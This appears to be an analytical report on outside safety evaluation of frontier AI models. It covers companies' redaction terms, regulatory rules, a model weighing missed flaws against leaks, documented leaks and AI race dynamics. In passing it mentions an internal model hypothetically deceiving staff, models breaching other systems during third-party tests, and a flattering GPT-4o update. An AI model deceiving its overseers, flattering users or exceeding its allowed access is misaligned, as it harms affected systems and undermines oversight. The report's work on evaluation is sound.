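OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It calls this openness about its limits "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale, the AI safety group, thought this could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

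Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can read the report in advance and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will test at least one of them.

The second restriction is more serious, because a model can do damage without being released. If Transluce found that an internal model was deceiving OpenAI's staff, its public report could not mention the finding. The finding would still reach people with authority, because Transluce will give its complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to that committee. Transluce calls the committee independent, but it is part of OpenAI's governance.

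### How the terms compare with the Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's September open letter set five minimum conditions for credible embedded evaluation. The table compares them with the terms that companies or their evaluators have made public.

| The Forum's condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no pay that depends on findings | METR takes no payment and publishes its own results. Anthropic pays Accenture, and signs off reports by new firms | Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control, subject to its two restrictions. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
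| Several evaluators with different expertise, who may report disagreements | METR, SecureBio and Accenture. METR published its disagreement over the warning threshold | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Openness about methods, access and terms, direct contact with the board, and redactions only to protect critical interests | Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that it had done so | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Apollo and Transluce can explain the effects, and Transluce can go to a board committee |
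| Protection from retaliation, with secure funding | Anthropic pays Accenture directly but would prefer pooled or government funding | OpenAI can't ask Apollo for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Access equal to that of senior staff who assess risks | Anthropic promised METR "employee-like" access | Selected models, records and staff |

The gap is clearest on redaction. The Forum would let a company redact to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, through a time-limited process. "Any non-public information" is much broader and could include an embarrassing email as well as a training method. Some of Anthropic's redactions might still meet the Forum's standard, because research methods that would speed up a rival are valuable intellectual property.

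The Forum does not object to payment as such. Anthropic's evaluation arrangement with Accenture is awkward because the two companies also announced a joint business group in December 2025 to help large firms adopt Claude. With that much business at stake, Accenture has a reason to avoid offending Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged the problem of paying its own evaluator when it announced the evaluation arrangement.

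Both companies come closer to meeting the Forum's conditions on openness about contract terms. OpenAI's earlier contracts kept their terms confidential, but Transluce has published the restrictions it is under and will report which requests for access OpenAI declined.

### European and Californian rules

The Forum's conditions have no legal force. The European Union and California both have rules on outside evaluation and disclosure, but neither gives evaluators a general right to publish what they find.

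The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, and signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them. A company may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar in safety to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

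Signatories to the code must send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model by the time they put it on the market, and they can redact the report only where national security law requires it. They include any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. Evaluators keep control over publishing their own findings, but because the code allows for confidentiality agreements, a company's contract can still limit what they publish. Signatories publish a summary of their own report where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and details whose release would weaken their safeguards.

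As in drug regulation, officials see more than the public does. However, an AI company doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is binding but demands less outside testing. It applies most fully to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved, though a company that used none could comply by reporting that.

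Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This SB 53 rule covers a company's own documents, not an evaluator's report, but METR negotiated a similar right to describe Anthropic's redactions.

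SB 53 also protects certain employees who work on serious safety risks. A company can't punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate. The list does not include private evaluators, so the law probably would not protect an employee who took the warning only to METR.

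## When is secrecy worth the testing it costs?

A company that lets METR read its internal records accepts some risk of a leak in return for a better chance of finding a fault. Refusing can be sensible if the leak would do more harm than the fault. The same is true when a weapons program turns away a test pilot or a phone maker turns away a carrier's engineer.

### The case for secrecy

Secrecy is easiest to justify when it denies attackers information. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD and that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 weaknesses in Firefox. Attackers with the same model could have found those weaknesses too, so it made sense to give defenders a head start. Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public "for now" over similar worries about misuse, according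 to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

But a head start is temporary. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was about as good at hacking, in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. And the argument for a head start is a reason to keep a model from criminals, but not from evaluators who would look for its faults.

Secrecy also protects investment. Stan reported that AI companies cited trade secrets when they sought control over what evaluators publish. Even the news that something is possible can help a competitor. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, notes that OpenAI began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Because a company profits from secrecy while its customers bear much of the harm from missed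 faults, a company left to itself will probably choose more secrecy than its customers would want.

Armed forces want surprise because an enemy who has never seen a weapon can't prepare for it. But surprise is worth little if the weapon fails, as American submariners found with the Mark 6 torpedo exploder. The developers of the proximity fuze kept it secret and still test-fired it extensively. Surprise is therefore a poor reason to skip trials, which armed forces can hold in secret at remote ranges with vetted testers.

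### A model of flaws and leaks

Some invented numbers show how a developer might weigh a missed flaw against a leak. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a product has a serious flaw, which would cost 100 (in millions of dollars, say) if nobody found it before release. Without outside testing, the expected loss is 30. Each outside tester has a 2% chance of finding the flaw and a 0.2% chance of leaking the secret. If the testers are independent and a leak costs *L*, however many people leak, the expected loss with *n* testers is

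30(0.98)^*n* + *L*(1 − 0.998^*n*)

The left-hand term is the expected loss from a flaw that everyone misses, and the right-hand term is the expected loss from a leak.

| Cost of a leak | Chance that each tester leaks | Best number of testers | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 187 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.2% | 61 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 0 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 55 | 21 |

One tester reduces the expected loss from the flaw by 0.6 but adds 0.002*L in expected loss from leaks, where L is the loss if a leak happens, so outside testing is worthwhile only if L is less than 300. Each additional tester helps less than the one before, because an earlier tester may already have found the flaw.

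In the last row, secure access, such as an enclave, cuts the chance of a leak to a tenth, which raises the best number of testers from none to about 55. This assumes that the testers remain as effective. If the security measures also halved each tester's chance of finding the flaw, the lowest possible loss would be about 28, and most of the benefit would be gone.

The formula leaves out delay. If each tester also delayed the release, adding a loss of 0.05 per tester, the best number of testers in the top row would fall from 187 to about 110.

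The model also treats testers as independent. Suppose instead that half of all serious flaws are invisible to everyone the company is willing to trust, and that each tester has a 4% chance of finding any one of the others. The average chance is still 2%, but the best number of testers falls to 88 and the expected loss rises from 4 to 17.

The most serious omission is harm to people outside the company. Suppose the flaw would cost the company 100 and its users 900, and a leak would cost the company 1,000. A company that counts only its own losses would use no outside testers, but about 61 would be best for the company and its users combined. A leak can also hurt outsiders, particularly if it gives criminals a dangerous model, and counting that harm would lower the best number of testers.

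Testing can also harm the owners of other systems, even when nobody leaks anything. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular, an outside testing firm, told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July 2026 that their models had breached other systems during its tests.

### How often outside testers leak

No reliable figure exists for how often outside testers leak. Companies rarely disclose how many people they trusted with a secret, and the public seldom hears about programs in which everyone kept quiet. But several leaks of AI models are well documented.

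In 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within days the full model appeared online, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023). Senators Hawley and Blumenthal thought Meta had done little vetting. In January 2024 a compressed version of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. VentureBeat reported that Mistral's chief executive blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The copy carried a watermark, which can help identify the source of a leak but can't recover the files.

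In November 2024, artists testing Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, let the public use it in protest at what they considered exploitation, according to Goldman's *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (2024). They leaked access to Sora but not the model itself, and Digital Trends reported that the access lasted about three hours. The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) reports that, according to OpenAI, hundreds of artists had taken part in the trial and had to keep confidential details to themselves.

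Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies, but members of a private online chat reportedly gained access on the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was with the help of information that hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training company. Anthropic had found no sign that the intruders affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. David Lindner, a security executive at another company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had legitimate access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. Anthropic itself had earlier revealed the model's existence by leaving details in a publicly accessible database.

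The invented leak rate of 0.2% per person is consistent with these cases. At that rate, there would be a 45% chance of at least one leak if 300 artists tested Sora, and a leak would be almost certain with 3,000 Mythos users. But we know about these cases only because somebody leaked, so they can't establish the true rate.

None of the four leaks came from a small team of professional evaluators. At the same rate, the six people Apollo Research is sending to OpenAI would have about a 1% chance of leaking. They may well be more careful, since they could lose future access if they leaked, but they will also see more valuable secrets.

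### Can secrecy make a race safer?

Secrecy might also protect the public by keeping competitors from provoking one another. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first powerful AI and found that teams can take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. Skipping realistic tests would be one such risk. Their model works like this:

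1. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1.
2. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score always wins.
3. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
4. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.
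5. The teams settle where none could do better by changing its own safety level, which economists call a Nash equilibrium.

If capabilities are public, the most capable team wins but takes only as much care as its lead allows. With a lead of Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.2 results in a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster.

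If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners and strong ones are careful. The most capable team still wins, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity *e* | Range of capability *µ* | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
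| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is never the most dangerous case, but it is almost impossible to achieve because a team would have to not know its own abilities. The practical choice is between the last two columns, and the bottom row shows that openness can be safer when rivals dislike each other less. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can keep rivals from building the trust they need for an agreement.

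The result depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, replaced it with a probability. If team *i* leads team *j* by *d* points, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−*md*))

Here e is the mathematical constant and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 99% chance when *m* is 10. Public information was riskier than private information only when small leads were highly decisive. Otherwise, letting distant rivals see that they needn't race reduced the risk more than showing close rivals how close they were increased it.

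The historical examples suggest that secrecy can make rivals race harder or keep them from racing. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In 1961 Washington learned that the Soviets had four, while the United States had 40. But the United States had more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of its build-up came after the mistake was corrected and can't be explained by it. Sputnik was a public success that led the United States to hurry its own satellite. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its neighbours to do the same. These examples were chosen to illustrate the theory, so they don't test it.

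Other economists have found different benefits in openness. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can stop at any time, and each would stop at high risk if the other did. They stop before the danger passes a certain limit if each sees immediately when the other stops, but both may race until disaster if the news travels too slowly. Faster news doesn't always help, because firms that only partly trust each other may each wait for proof that the other has stopped instead of stopping first. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that laboratories would slow to a coordinated pace if all of them published their capability findings at once, because none could get ahead. That is an ideal case, and publishing would also share dangerous findings with attackers.

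Evidence from actual behaviour is limited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants, in pairs, chose repeatedly between safe steps and faster, riskier ones. The odds of a risky step were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had taken one. People who were ahead tended to be more careful, though this result was sensitive to the statistical method. Both preregistered hypotheses failed, so these findings are exploratory. The experiment also had no group that couldn't see its rival, so it can't show whether secrecy would have helped.

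This is a weak argument for secrecy in general. It is an even weaker one for avoiding outside tests, because the danger in these models comes from what competitors learn, and they learn nothing from an evaluator who keeps the results confidential.

### What to hide, and for how long

Hiding a design usually limits testing less than other kinds of secrecy do. Ford's customers damaged its aluminium truck beds without knowing what was new about them, and the researchers who checked Theranos's results never saw its machines. Hiding the design limits testing more when a fault is rare or hidden, since testers may then need to examine the design.

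Hiding a product's existence prevents much more testing, because the developer can use only testers it trusts with the whole secret. Microsoft could not have given Recall to Windows Insiders without announcing it. This kind of secrecy makes most sense for a short period before a launch, or for a weapon that depends on surprise.

Hiding test results stops other people from checking them or avoiding the faults they reveal, though it doesn't reduce the number of trials. Secrecy is most defensible when a result would serve as instructions for an attack. Even then, the developer can tell the people who need to know. Ding modelled a laboratory that finds a hazard and can warn the public, although a rival may take the warning as a sign of progress and speed up. In his numerical example, 61% of public warnings provoke the rival. If the laboratory can also warn defenders confidentially, the figure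 falls to 8%, because an advanced laboratory then warns the public only when doing so is unlikely to provoke the rival. The overall reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large. These numbers are illustrative, but they support giving defenders information that competitors don't get.

Temporary secrecy is easier to justify than permanent secrecy because most secrets lose value over time. If the harm from a leak falls from 1,000 to 100 once defenders have fixed their systems, the best number of testers in the earlier model rises from none to 61. A developer should therefore bring in more testers as the danger passes. An agreed end date, like the one in an embargo on a security flaw, makes it harder to put this off indefinitely.

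Remote access is also much safer than handing over a copy, because the developer can cut it off after a leak. Sora's testers lost their access within hours, while Mistral could not recall its files.

Releases also differ in whether they can be undone. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update within days, but a company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. A flaw in an irreversible release does more harm, so more testing is worthwhile. If the harm from the flaw in the earlier model were 1,000 instead of 100, outside testing would be worthwhile unless the harm from a leak were more than 3,000. A company that is about to publish the weights anyway also has little to lose if a tester leaks them a few weeks early, so it has the least excuse for keeping testers out.
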